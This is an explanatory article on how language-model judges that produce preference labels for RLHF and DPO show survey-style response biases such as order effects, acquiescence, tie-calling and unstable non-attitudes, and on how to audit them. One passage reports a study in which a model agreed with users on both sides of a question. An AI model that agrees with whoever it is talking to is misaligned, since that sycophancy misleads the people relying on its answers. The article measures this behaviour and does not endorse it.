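# Survey response biases in preference labels produced by language models

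## How does a language model produce preference labels, and in what sense is it a survey respondent?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. Developers of language models collect hundreds of thousands of these labels and train other models on them to produce more answers like the preferred ones. People once produced nearly all of the labels, but language models now produce a large share, mostly because using them costs much less. A language model that compares or scores answers is usually called a judge, and the model that learns from the labels is called the policy.

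People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, and small changes in wording or order shift their answers. A response bias is a systematic shift in answers caused by something other than what the researcher wants to measure. Survey researchers have methods for finding and correcting response biases in people. How well these methods carry over to a language model judge depends on how the model produces its labels and how much it has in common with a person filling in a questionnaire.

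### One label from start to finish

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of human verdicts on the replies of many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user picked GPT-4's reply. The label consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It omits the user's reason, so nobody can tell from the label whether GPT-4's reply won because it was right, cautious or longer.

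A language model can take the user's place as judge. The developer samples two answers to a prompt and puts the prompt and answers into a template with an instruction. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a multiple-choice template. It shows the conversation, then a principle to judge by, then the two responses as options (A) and (B), and ends where the letter of the answer should come. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the developer reads off the probabilities of A and B and rescales them to add up to one. If the result is 0.6 and 0.4, the developer can keep both numbers as a soft label or round them to 1 and 0 to get a hard one. Soft labels worked much better for Bai and colleagues. They suspect this is because the judge was well calibrated, meaning that when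 it put 60% on an option, that option was right roughly 60% of the time.

The principle is the survey question here. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. They report that varying the principle made the later stages of training more robust, though this was an impression from looking at results, not a measured effect.

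Many judges write out some reasoning before giving a verdict. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) first asked the model to explain which answer was better, then included that explanation in a second call and asked it to choose. The reasoning usually comes down in favor of one option, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited their reasoning judge's probabilities to between 40 and 60%.

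A judging prompt can also be much longer than Anthropic's template. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes one from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the judge to give a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie. It also instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, presumably because its designers worried that these would bias the verdict. Such an instruction is easy to add, but its presence in the prompt is not evidence that it works.

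### Choosing, scoring and ticking boxes

Pairwise choice is the most direct way to get a label, but a judge can also score each answer separately. Lee and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives a score of 7.5. The answer with the higher score is then labeled as preferred. According to Lambert, developers who have scores usually keep only which answer scored higher and discard the size of the gap. Meta used the size of the gap in training its Llama 2 models, then stopped using it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. A developer can also skip the label and use the score itself as the reward in training, as Lee and colleagues did in one of their experiments.

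A third format is the checklist, or rubric. Lambert gives one with ten criteria for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are close to factual (are there exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period?) and others are matters of taste (does the language stimulate curiosity?). The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the developer adds up the results, often with weights. Another rubric prompt that Lambert reprints allows weights of up to 5 for essential points and negative weights for common mistakes. The developer can use the total to rank two answers, which produces a label, or use it directly as a reward. The use as a reward spread in late 2024 and 2025 for tasks where no program can check the answer.

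Which survey effects can arise depends on the format. When a judge compares a pair, the order of the two items can matter. On a scale, the judge may favour particular numbers or the end points. On a checklist, it may answer "yes" too often, as agreeable survey respondents do.

### How a label becomes training

The standard treatment of preference labels goes back to a statistical model for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score *r* and makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend on the difference between the two scores:

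$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves these chances unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only relative quality, as Liu and colleagues stress.

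A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. The developer trains it on labelled pairs, adjusting it so that the formula, applied to its scores, gives a high probability to the recorded verdicts. For a soft label of 0.6, the best fit is a score about 0.4 points higher for the preferred answer. For a hard label taken by itself, a larger lead always fits better. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

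Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It gives an answer a high score if the policy now assigns it a higher probability than a frozen copy of the starting model does. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, so training on each label pushes the policy to widen the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert notes that the probabilities of both answers often fall during training, with the rejected answer's falling further.

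Neither method has a term for how the judge reached a verdict. If judges systematically pick longer answers, the formula treats longer answers as better, and the policy will learn to write them.

### From human labels to model labels

Early assistants learned from people's choices. *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, was the first large documented effort to have a language model make some of these choices instead. Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and added 182,831 comparisons by a language model for harmlessness. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

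In September 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested model labels against human labels on equal terms. They trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, then had people compare the results. For summaries, raters preferred the human-label policy to a baseline trained on neither set of labels 73% of the time, and the model-label policy 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. When raters compared the two summary policies directly, they split evenly. The model-label policy did better on harmlessness, where raters judged 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy.

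This is good evidence that model labels work for training, but weaker evidence that they are unbiased, because two policies can please raters equally often for different reasons. Both policies also wrote longer replies than the baseline, which may have swayed the raters, although both still beat the baseline after a correction for length.

By 2025 and 2026, model labels had become routine. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Most of the popular public datasets for DPO contain synthetic preferences, and he advises newcomers to try AI feedback first. Some recent recipes don't need a judge for every pair. Ai2, for Olmo 3, and Hugging Face, for SmolLM 3, paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a very small one and took the large model's answer as the chosen one. NVIDIA still mixes human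 labels with model feedback, and Lambert reports that companies still regard their human data as a major advantage.

His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data is "low-noise and high-bias". The description of synthetic data seems right, but survey research suggests that human data is more biased than he allows.

### Labelling as answering a survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that collecting labels is a form of survey data collection, and that people who build AI systems should learn from survey research. They wrote about human labellers. A labelling task and a survey look almost the same on screen, with a prompt, a question and a fixed set of answer choices. Both need answers that capture the respondent's actual judgment and respondents who represent the relevant population.

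Eckman and colleagues distinguish labelling tasks from surveys, which ask many different questions, mostly about the respondent, and use the replies to estimate something about a population. A labelling task repeats one question about many external objects, and the goal is to predict labels for unseen cases. Preference labelling is closer to a survey than most labelling is, because "which of these is more helpful?" asks for an opinion, and survey researchers find that replies to opinion questions are the most sensitive to context.

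An experiment supports the comparison. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, randomly assigning each person to one of five versions of the same labelling form. People labelled tweets as hate speech 26.8% of the time when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% of the time when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language. The models they trained on the five sets of labels also differed slightly, with balanced accuracy on offensive language ranging from 77.2% to 80.2%. Since the tweets were the same in every version, the layout of the form had affected the models. Kern and colleagues wrote that it was not yet known whether language models would react to the form in the same way.

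To explain such effects, survey researchers divide the process of answering into steps. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) divided answering an attitude question into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. This account became standard through *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Rasinski. According to Rosenfeld Media's *Survey book of the month, February 2011* (2011), respondents work out what the question means, recall relevant memories and fill in the gaps, combine them into a view, and then fit that view to one of the available categories, perhaps editing it first. People can move back and forth between the steps. The scheme is more useful for classifying errors than for describing how people actually think.

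The four steps of answering a survey question also sort a judge's errors quite well. In the question about South Africa's president, "better" may mean correct or courteous, and the judge's instruction may not specify which (comprehension). A judge trained on outdated text may take Zuma to be the right answer (retrieval). The judge also has to weigh a correct name against unneeded caveats (judgment) and turn the result into the letter B or a 7 out of 10 (response). Only the last step can be inspected directly, through the probabilities of the letters or numbers.

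The four steps describe a respondent who makes the effort to complete them. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that many respondents do not, and called their behaviour satisficing, which means giving a good-enough answer with the least effort. A satisficing respondent may take the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the statement says, or tick the same column for every question. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, values the idea because it adds motivation, which the four-step account had neglected.

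### Where the analogy fails

Motivation is also the part of the comparison with human respondents that fits a language model judge least. Eckman and colleagues describe people who learn to answer "no" because "yes" brings follow-up questions, and a study in which labellers flagged fewer tweets as the session went on. A judge that receives each pair in a separate call produces its hundred-thousandth label under the same conditions as its first. It may still pick the first acceptable answer or say yes too often, but boredom cannot be the cause. Survey remedies that work by keeping people interested therefore won't help, while remedies that rearrange the question might work whatever the cause is. The closest thing to effort in a judge is the reasoning it writes before the verdict, and Lee and colleagues found that labels were consistently closer to human ones when the judge was asked for such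 reasoning.

Unlike a human respondent, a language model judge keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the developer puts it into the prompt. Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that people who are asked the same question in a series of interviews often change their answer, and conclude that most respondents reply with whatever is at the top of their heads. This is hard to study in one person, who remembers the last interview and may have changed in the meantime, so survey researchers usually give two versions of a question to two comparable groups. Because a judge has no memory of earlier calls, a researcher can give it the same pair a thousand times, or in both orders, without earlier answers affecting later ones.

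A researcher who takes every label from one model judge loses the independence of separate respondents. Collecting more replies reduces random error but not a shared bias, because the expected squared error of an average over *n* independent replies is the bias squared plus the variance divided by *n*. Suppose a judge favours the longer answer by five percentage points. With 100 labels, the random error of a percentage is also about five points, so the bias is hard to see. With 10,000 labels, the random error is half a point and the bias is still five. People share biases too, so this is a difference of degree, but a survey of 10,000 people draws on 10,000 sets of habits and opinions, while 10,000 labels from one judge draw on only one. The second of the two needs that Eckman and colleagues name, a representative set of respondents, also has no obvious counterpart, because nobody drew the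 judge from a population.

### Noise, presentation bias and attribute bias

Random error is one reason a preference label can be wrong. If a developer asks a judge about the same pair five times, in the same words and the same order, and gets A, A, B, A, B, the verdicts vary because of the way language models sample their output. Developers often switch sampling off to get the same verdict every time, which makes the judge repeatable but no more accurate.

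A judge that picks whichever answer comes first has a presentation bias, a response bias caused by how the developer puts the question: the order, wording, scale or surrounding text. Attribute bias is a judge's excess preference for a feature of the answer itself. For example, a judge might pick a padded answer over a shorter, better one in either order and on every repetition.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the difference matters so much. The logarithm of the odds that A wins is the difference between the two scores. For a biased judge, split it into the true difference in quality *q*, the undeserved credit *a* that A gets for a feature such as its length, and the advantage *p* of standing first:

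$$\text{log-odds of A} = q + a + p \ \text{ (A shown first)}, \qquad q + a - p \ \text{ (A shown second)}$$

Let *q* + *a* be 0.4 and *p* be 0.8. The judge then picks A 77% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The two figures contradict each other, so the order effect is plain to see, and averaging the two log-odds removes it. (Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, which gives 58% here, close to the 60% of a judge with no order effect.)

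But swapping the answers cannot show how much of the 0.4 comes from quality and how much from length. It could all be quality, or it could be a quality difference of −0.2 plus a length credit of 0.6, in which case the judge prefers A even though A is the worse answer. The judge gives the same replies in both cases, and asking in another form won't distinguish them if the judge credits length in every form. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the judge, such as the verdicts of careful human readers. Even testing whether padding raises an answer's score requires someone to know that the padding adds nothing.

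## How can a response bias be told apart from noise and from a real preference?

Survey researchers look for response biases with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different form of the same question. An interviewer might ask one group whether the government should allow something and the other whether it should forbid it. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so if "no, don't allow it" is much more common than "yes, forbid it", the wording is responsible.

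Because a judge has no memory of earlier calls, a researcher can give it the same case in every form and compare the verdicts case by case. This is more precise than using different cases for each form, because differences between the cases cancel out. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 calls. If the judge sees 500 pairs of answers in one form and 500 other pairs in another, the difference in the share of A verdicts has a standard error of about three percentage points. If it sees the same 500 pairs in both forms and one verdict in twenty changes, the standard error is one point.

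The case-by-case comparison also catches effects that cancel out. Suppose a new form changes ten verdicts in a hundred from A to B and ten others from B to A. A split ballot would show the same share of A verdicts in both groups, so the form would seem to have no effect. Comparing the two verdicts for each pair would show that a fifth of the verdicts changed.

### Survey experiments on nine language models

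Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made the first broad attempt to run survey experiments on language models. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and changed each one in a way known to shift people's answers.

| Effect | Change to the question | What people tend to do | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
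| Acquiescence | A neutral question becomes "Wouldn't you agree that…?" | Agree more often | 176 |
| Allow/forbid | "Allow" becomes "forbid" | Refuse to allow more readily than they forbid | 40 |
| Option order | The list of options is reversed | Favour options at the top of a written list | 271 |
| Opinion floating | A "don't know" option joins a scale that has a middle | Leave the middle option | 126 |
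| Odd/even scale | The scale loses or gains its middle option | Choose mild options when there is no middle | 126 |

The other 1,839 of the 2,578 question pairs were controls that differed only in spelling, with wrong letters or scrambled letters inside words. Earlier research had found that people can understand text despite such errors, so a respondent who behaves like a person should give the same answers to both versions.

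Nine models answered every form 50 times. For acquiescence, the difference measure counts how often a model chose the suggested option *a*:

$$\Delta = \text{count}_{\text{leading}}(a) - \text{count}_{\text{neutral}}(a)$$

If a model's answer is that the country is "more united" in 20 of 50 responses to a neutral question and 29 of 50 responses to a leading one, the difference is 18 percentage points. Tjuatja and colleagues averaged these differences over all questions of a type and tested whether the average was zero. They defined a similar difference for each of the other effects, with positive numbers indicating a change in the direction of the human bias, and applied the same measures to the misspelled questions.

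No model matched the human pattern on all five effects. Six of the nine models agreed more with leading questions, by up to 18.5 points, but Llama 2 13B agreed 11.9 points less. In the test of "allow" versus "forbid" wording, the three Llama 2 base models' answers shifted 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction from people's, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's shifted 25 points in the same direction as people's.

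All nine models also reacted to misspellings. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the acquiescence questions moved by 5.5 points when the question became leading and by 28.7 points in the opposite direction when one of the scrambling methods garbled the words. The larger shift from garbling makes it hard to attribute much of the 5.5-point shift to a tendency to agree, though without this control it would have looked like a mild, human-like acquiescence bias.

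The option-order measure, one of the five, is difficult to interpret. It compares how often a model picked the top option in the reversed list with how often it did so in the original list, so a model that always picked the top option would score zero. The conclusion holds without this measure, since no model showed all four of the other effects either.

Developers usually use chat models as judges, so the comparison between base and chat models is the most relevant to judging. The Llama 2 chat models, which were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reacted less than the base models to most of the changes that bias people, but more to misspellings. In 21 of the 27 comparisons where a misspelling significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chat version.

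These results are weak evidence of the size of any bias in a present-day judge. The models date from 2023 and are obsolete, and they answered questions about politics and family life instead of comparing answers and producing preference labels. Tjuatja and colleagues also collected no new human replies, so they could compare the direction of an effect with the human one but not its size. The design is still useful. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) applies the misspelling control to judges that must answer A, B or None, and counts how often a judge's verdict on a noisy text differs from its verdict on the clean one.

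### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have found that people who are confident of an opinion are less affected by the form of the question. This matters because some unsure respondents may have no opinion to report. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their models, using the spread of the 50 answers to measure uncertainty, and found no consistent relationship between uncertainty and the effect of question form.

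In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. He concluded that many respondents had no settled view and answered anyway, giving what are called non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could explain most of the instability, even if people's attitudes were fairly stable. A researcher should discard the unstable answers if Converse is right, but rewrite the questions if Achen is.

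Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply Converse's idea to the people who label data for language models. They place labels on a spectrum according to how much information each carries about what the person values. Non-attitudes carry none. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, carry some. Genuine preferences carry the most, and should stay the same when the question is asked on another date or in different words. They put measurement artifacts, such as a rating from somebody who did not read the answer, in a separate category.

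A researcher can test whether a person's answers are consistent by asking about the same item again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or checking whether the person takes the same position on related items. Instability over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. But a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researcher meant something broader will pass all of these tests, as will a language model judge that always prefers longer answers.

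In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply from the same model ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. The classification relies heavily on the researchers' judgment of the content. They count a big swing on a greeting as a non-attitude because they cannot imagine a reason for it, which is sensible but subjective. Since they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

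In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues drew five raters at a time for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. So the inconsistent ratings were not random scatter around the same average, and collecting more of them would not have removed the difference.

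The measure of inconsistency here, though, compares the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, with the spread of all their ratings, rather than asking them the same question twice. A person who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent, while one who rates them all 90 would look reliable. Some verdicts would also flip between any two random draws of five raters. The result shows that the choice of raters changes the labels, but not that the excluded raters had no preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

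Repeat tests are even less informative for a judge with sampling switched off, since it will usually repeat its verdict even when it has no basis for choosing. It is more informative to test whether a model agrees with opposite statements. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a model that agreed with users on one side of cats versus dogs in 100% of trials and with users on the other side in 95%. On the shape of the Earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. The model seems to have no settled view on cats and dogs, although a tendency to agree with users would produce the same replies.

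### Should a judge be allowed to call a tie?

Surveys can offer a "don't know" option for respondents who have no opinion. Survey researchers have found that this can change the distribution of answers dramatically, but they disagree about whether it improves the data. Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that it did not make the remaining answers more reliable, and that it attracted people who were making little effort. Leaving the option out can also cause problems, because people who don't know may choose a middle answer instead. Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith asked follow-up questions of people who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree", and reported in 2014 that most of them meant "I don't know".

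For preference labels, the equivalent is a tie option. Without one, nobody can recover how many pairs were really ties, as a proof in *BayesJudge* (2026) shows. Let $\pi_A$ be the share of pairs in which A is really preferred, $\pi_T$ the share of ties, and *a* the chance that a forced choice turns a tie into a vote for A. The observed share of votes for A is

$$q = \pi_A + a\,\pi_T$$

A result of 60% for A could mean that A is better in 60% of pairs and B in 40%, or that A is better in 40%, B is better in 20%, and the remaining 40% are ties that split evenly. Collecting more forced choices cannot distinguish these two cases.

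As one would expect, people choose ties more often when two models are closely matched. In Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models, the median tie rate across pairs of models is 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). Discarding the ties makes differences between models look bigger than they are.

Judges' ties also partly reflect how similar the answers are. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), pairs of summaries that judges called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs on which they gave a verdict in both orders. The difference is modest, and the tie rate depends on the judge at least as much as on the answers. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Gemma answered None 89% of the time on clean texts, while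 GPT chose A or B 98% of the time.

A judge that calls too many ties also misses real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this with 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out or weakened a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The incomplete answer had citations and source labels, so the judge's prompt had to keep these from influencing the choice. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer every time. Judges began to call ties as the instructions to ignore presentation became stricter. With a prompt to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the complete answer only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. GPT-5.5 picked it only 2% of the time with the strictest prompt, which required ties and which Zhao and colleagues included as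 a stress test.

The same judges still picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost verdicts by rewriting both answers in a common format without citations before comparing them, which cost more than five times as much as a single call.

Ties between separately scored answers can also hide a preference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), two responses to the same prompt got identical scores 67% of the time. When GPT-5 saw both responses together, it almost always chose one, even though it could have called a tie. It was right on 66.3% of the pairs with small differences in quality and on 94.1% of those with large ones. The accuracy on small differences is far from reliable, but a developer who accepted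 the ties would have discarded that information.

A tie option seems worth having as long as developers check what causes the ties, because an even split can come from a strong order effect rather than indifference. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examines cases where four calls to a judge, covering both orders of the answers, split two against two. In 905 of 929 such splits from the judge Qwen, with sampling switched off, the model chose the first answer shown in all four calls.

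Developers must also decide how to train on a tie. Recording it as a soft label of 0.5 pushes the two responses' scores together in the Bradley–Terry model, while dropping the pair means only the other labels determine the scores. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a third practice, used to choose among candidate solutions. The judge compares each pair in both orders and may report no preference. If the two verdicts disagree, the winner is picked at random, which replaces a possible bias with noise.

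### How to audit a judge

An audit can combine the split-ballot logic with the repeat test. The developer takes a sample of pairs like the ones they want labeled, runs each pair twice with an identical prompt, and records how often the verdict changes, which is the noise rate. The developer then changes only one feature, such as the order of the answers, and records how often the verdict changes this time.

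Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open-weight judges with sampling turned off. Repeating the same prompt changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47 of them, depending on the judge. Noise therefore cannot explain the changes.

When sampling is on, the comparison takes more care. Suppose the judge picks A with probability *p* in the original form and *p′* in the changed form. Two verdicts from different forms disagree with probability *p*(1 − *p′*) + *p′*(1 − *p*). Two verdicts from the same form also disagree sometimes, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the original form and 2*p′*(1 − *p′*) in the changed one. Subtracting the average of these two noise rates leaves

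$$\text{excess disagreement} = (p - p')^2$$

For example, if the change lowers the chance of A from 90% to 60%, verdicts from different forms disagree 42% of the time. Repeated verdicts from the same form disagree 18% of the time for the original and 48% for the changed form, an average of 33%. The excess is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 drop in the chance of A. The developer should repeat both forms, because the change may also make the judge noisier.

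Because the rise in disagreement is the square of the shift, a shift of five percentage points on every pair raises disagreement by only a quarter of a point. Comparing rates of change will miss this shift, which could matter a great deal over 100,000 labels. The direction of the changes is a much more sensitive measure. The share of pairs that go from A to B, minus the share that go from B to A, equals *p* − *p′*, so the same shift appears as five points. Noise adds equally to both shares and cancels out.

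The direction of the flips also distinguishes a general bias from instability. Shaik and colleagues point out that a high flip rate after a swap does not show whether the judge favours the first position, favours the second, or reacts differently from pair to pair. Suppose 30 verdicts flip. If the judge chose whichever answer was shown first in 15 of those pairs, there is no sign of an overall lean. If it did so in 25, chance is a poor explanation, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven only about three times in 10,000. The judge is unreliable in both cases, but only in the second will it consistently skew labels towards one position when the answers are shown in a fixed order.

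The noise rate has to measure noise alone. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority over 50 runs, but the order of the answers varied at random between runs, so the figure mixes noise with any order effect. With sampling off, the noise rate is close to zero, so any change that tips a nearly even verdict looks like an effect. A better baseline in that case is how often verdicts change after a harmless edit, such as a typo in the instructions. Tjuatja and colleagues misspelled their questions for the same reason.

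An average can also obscure an effect that is concentrated in one domain. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares the flip rates of 11 models with a 5% noise baseline. Changing a person's credentials flipped 5.8% of decisions overall, barely more than noise, but 22.6% of decisions in finance. The sample must be large enough to detect such differences. If noise changes 5% of verdicts and the new form changes 10%, a standard one-sided test will detect the difference less than 40% of the time with 50 pairs and about 85% of the time with 200.

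An effect that passes these tests is a presentation bias if the changed feature is the order of the answers or the label on an option. The effect is harder to interpret if the feature is part of the answer itself. Zhao and colleagues added citations and source labels to one of two answers with the same content, and GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with the additions 85.8% of the time. When they added the parts separately, they found that source labels had a strong effect and that extra length could not explain the preference. They could call the preference a bias only because they had built the pairs so that the additions gave the reader no new information.

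## Do language models tend to say yes?

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In 1999, Krosnick estimated the effect in people at about 10%, and survey designers often avoid yes/no and agree/disagree questions because of it. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to deference, because respondents feel that the questionnaire represents someone in authority and contradicting it seems rude. Others, following Krosnick, attribute it to satisficing, in which respondents agree because that takes less effort than looking for objections.

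Some language models lean towards yes when they act as judges, but about as many lean towards no, and the direction can differ between two models of the same family. A general lean towards yes was a reasonable guess, because a judge could have learned it from human text or from training on the approval of people who like agreement.

### Yes and no on legal texts

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on nine legal text classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five phrasings. The neutral one offers two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. The others are "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". Braun wanted a cleaner test than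 the earlier one on 176 questions, which had relied on the ambiguous "wouldn't you".

In English, turning the neutral choice into a yes/no question made models choose the second option, now "no", 31% to 203% more often. The largest percentages partly reflect small starting counts, but the gain was still large as a share of the 3,394 English questions, at 15 to 41 percentage points. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, for example, "no" answers more than tripled for Mistral and fell by a quarter for GPT-4o.

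Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it means disagreement or agreement, but the evidence for the agreement case compares opposite answers. In the "disagree" question, "no" means that the clause is valid. For all but one model, "no" was more common there than the second option was in the neutral form, but that option is "void". The matching answer is the first option, "valid", and "no" was less common than that for every model. Llama 3.1 8B chose "valid" 2,915 times in the neutral form, but said "no" to the disagree question only 1,390 times.

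The agree and disagree questions are opposites, so a model that went by content alone would say yes to exactly one of them, and its two yes rates would add up to 100%. The English counts give these figures:

| Model | Second option, neutral form | "No" to plain yes/no question | "Yes" to "agree?" | "Yes" to "disagree?" | Sum of the two yes rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
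| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the five sums are well above 100%, which suggests a preference for "yes", if anything. In every other form, models rejected the proposed answer more often than in the neutral form, by saying "no" to one question and "yes" to its opposite. Part of that rise may come from the neutral form, which always listed the eventual "yes" answer first and so would inflate its share if a model favours first options. Braun also used only one prompt per phrasing. The data show convincingly that the form of the question matters, but they do not show that models prefer "no".

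In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from a strict standard for what counts as wise. They described a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asked 16 models whether using the tool was a wise choice. They also asked the reverse, for instance whether using it was a mistake. On the original wording, all 16 said "yes" less often than they should have. Twelve were still reluctant to call using the tool wise after the reversed questions had cancelled out any preference for a word. Among these, Mistral, phi-4 and three Gemma models said "yes" to "wise" 19% to 36% of the time and "yes" to "unwise" or "a mistake" 75% to 90% of the time, so they were applying a strict standard. The other four models, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4 32B, mostly said "no" to both versions, so they do have a bias toward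 "no".

Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and a Mistral Small 24B appear in this experiment too. All three applied a strict standard and slightly favored "yes", which fits this report's reading of the legal data better than Braun's.

### Yes-sayers and no-sayers

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026), Hasan, Greff and Grissom tested 29 models on short inferences with words such as "might" and "probably". One prompt states that Savir might be at the party and asks whether it is true that Savir will probably be there; the correct answer is no. The researchers measured bias as accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus accuracy on questions where "no" is correct, so a model that always says "yes" scores +1 and one that always says "no" scores −1.

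Fifteen models leaned towards yes and fourteen towards no. Scores ranged from +0.84 (towards yes) for the smallest Qwen3 model to −0.66 (towards no) for the smallest Gemma 4. A judge's maker and size did not predict its direction, so a developer has to measure it. Within the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model scored −0.57, the 8-billion one +0.28 and the 14-billion one −0.39. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25. Developers cannot infer the direction from overall accuracy either, since the smallest Qwen3 model got 54.8% right while answering "yes" to nearly everything.

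Hasan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could. This probably makes the biases look larger than they would be in use, because many models used as judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When Dong and colleagues switched reasoning on for the three Qwen3.5 models that were biased toward "no", their measure of reluctance to say "yes" fell by 30% to 41%.

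Personality questionnaires show the same pattern. They mix statements such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool", and people who agree with the first kind usually disagree with the second. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 20,993 people with 56 models. For statements about worry and calm, the correlation between agreement with the two kinds was −0.82 across people and +0.68 across models. Models that agreed more than others with one kind usually also agreed more with its opposite.

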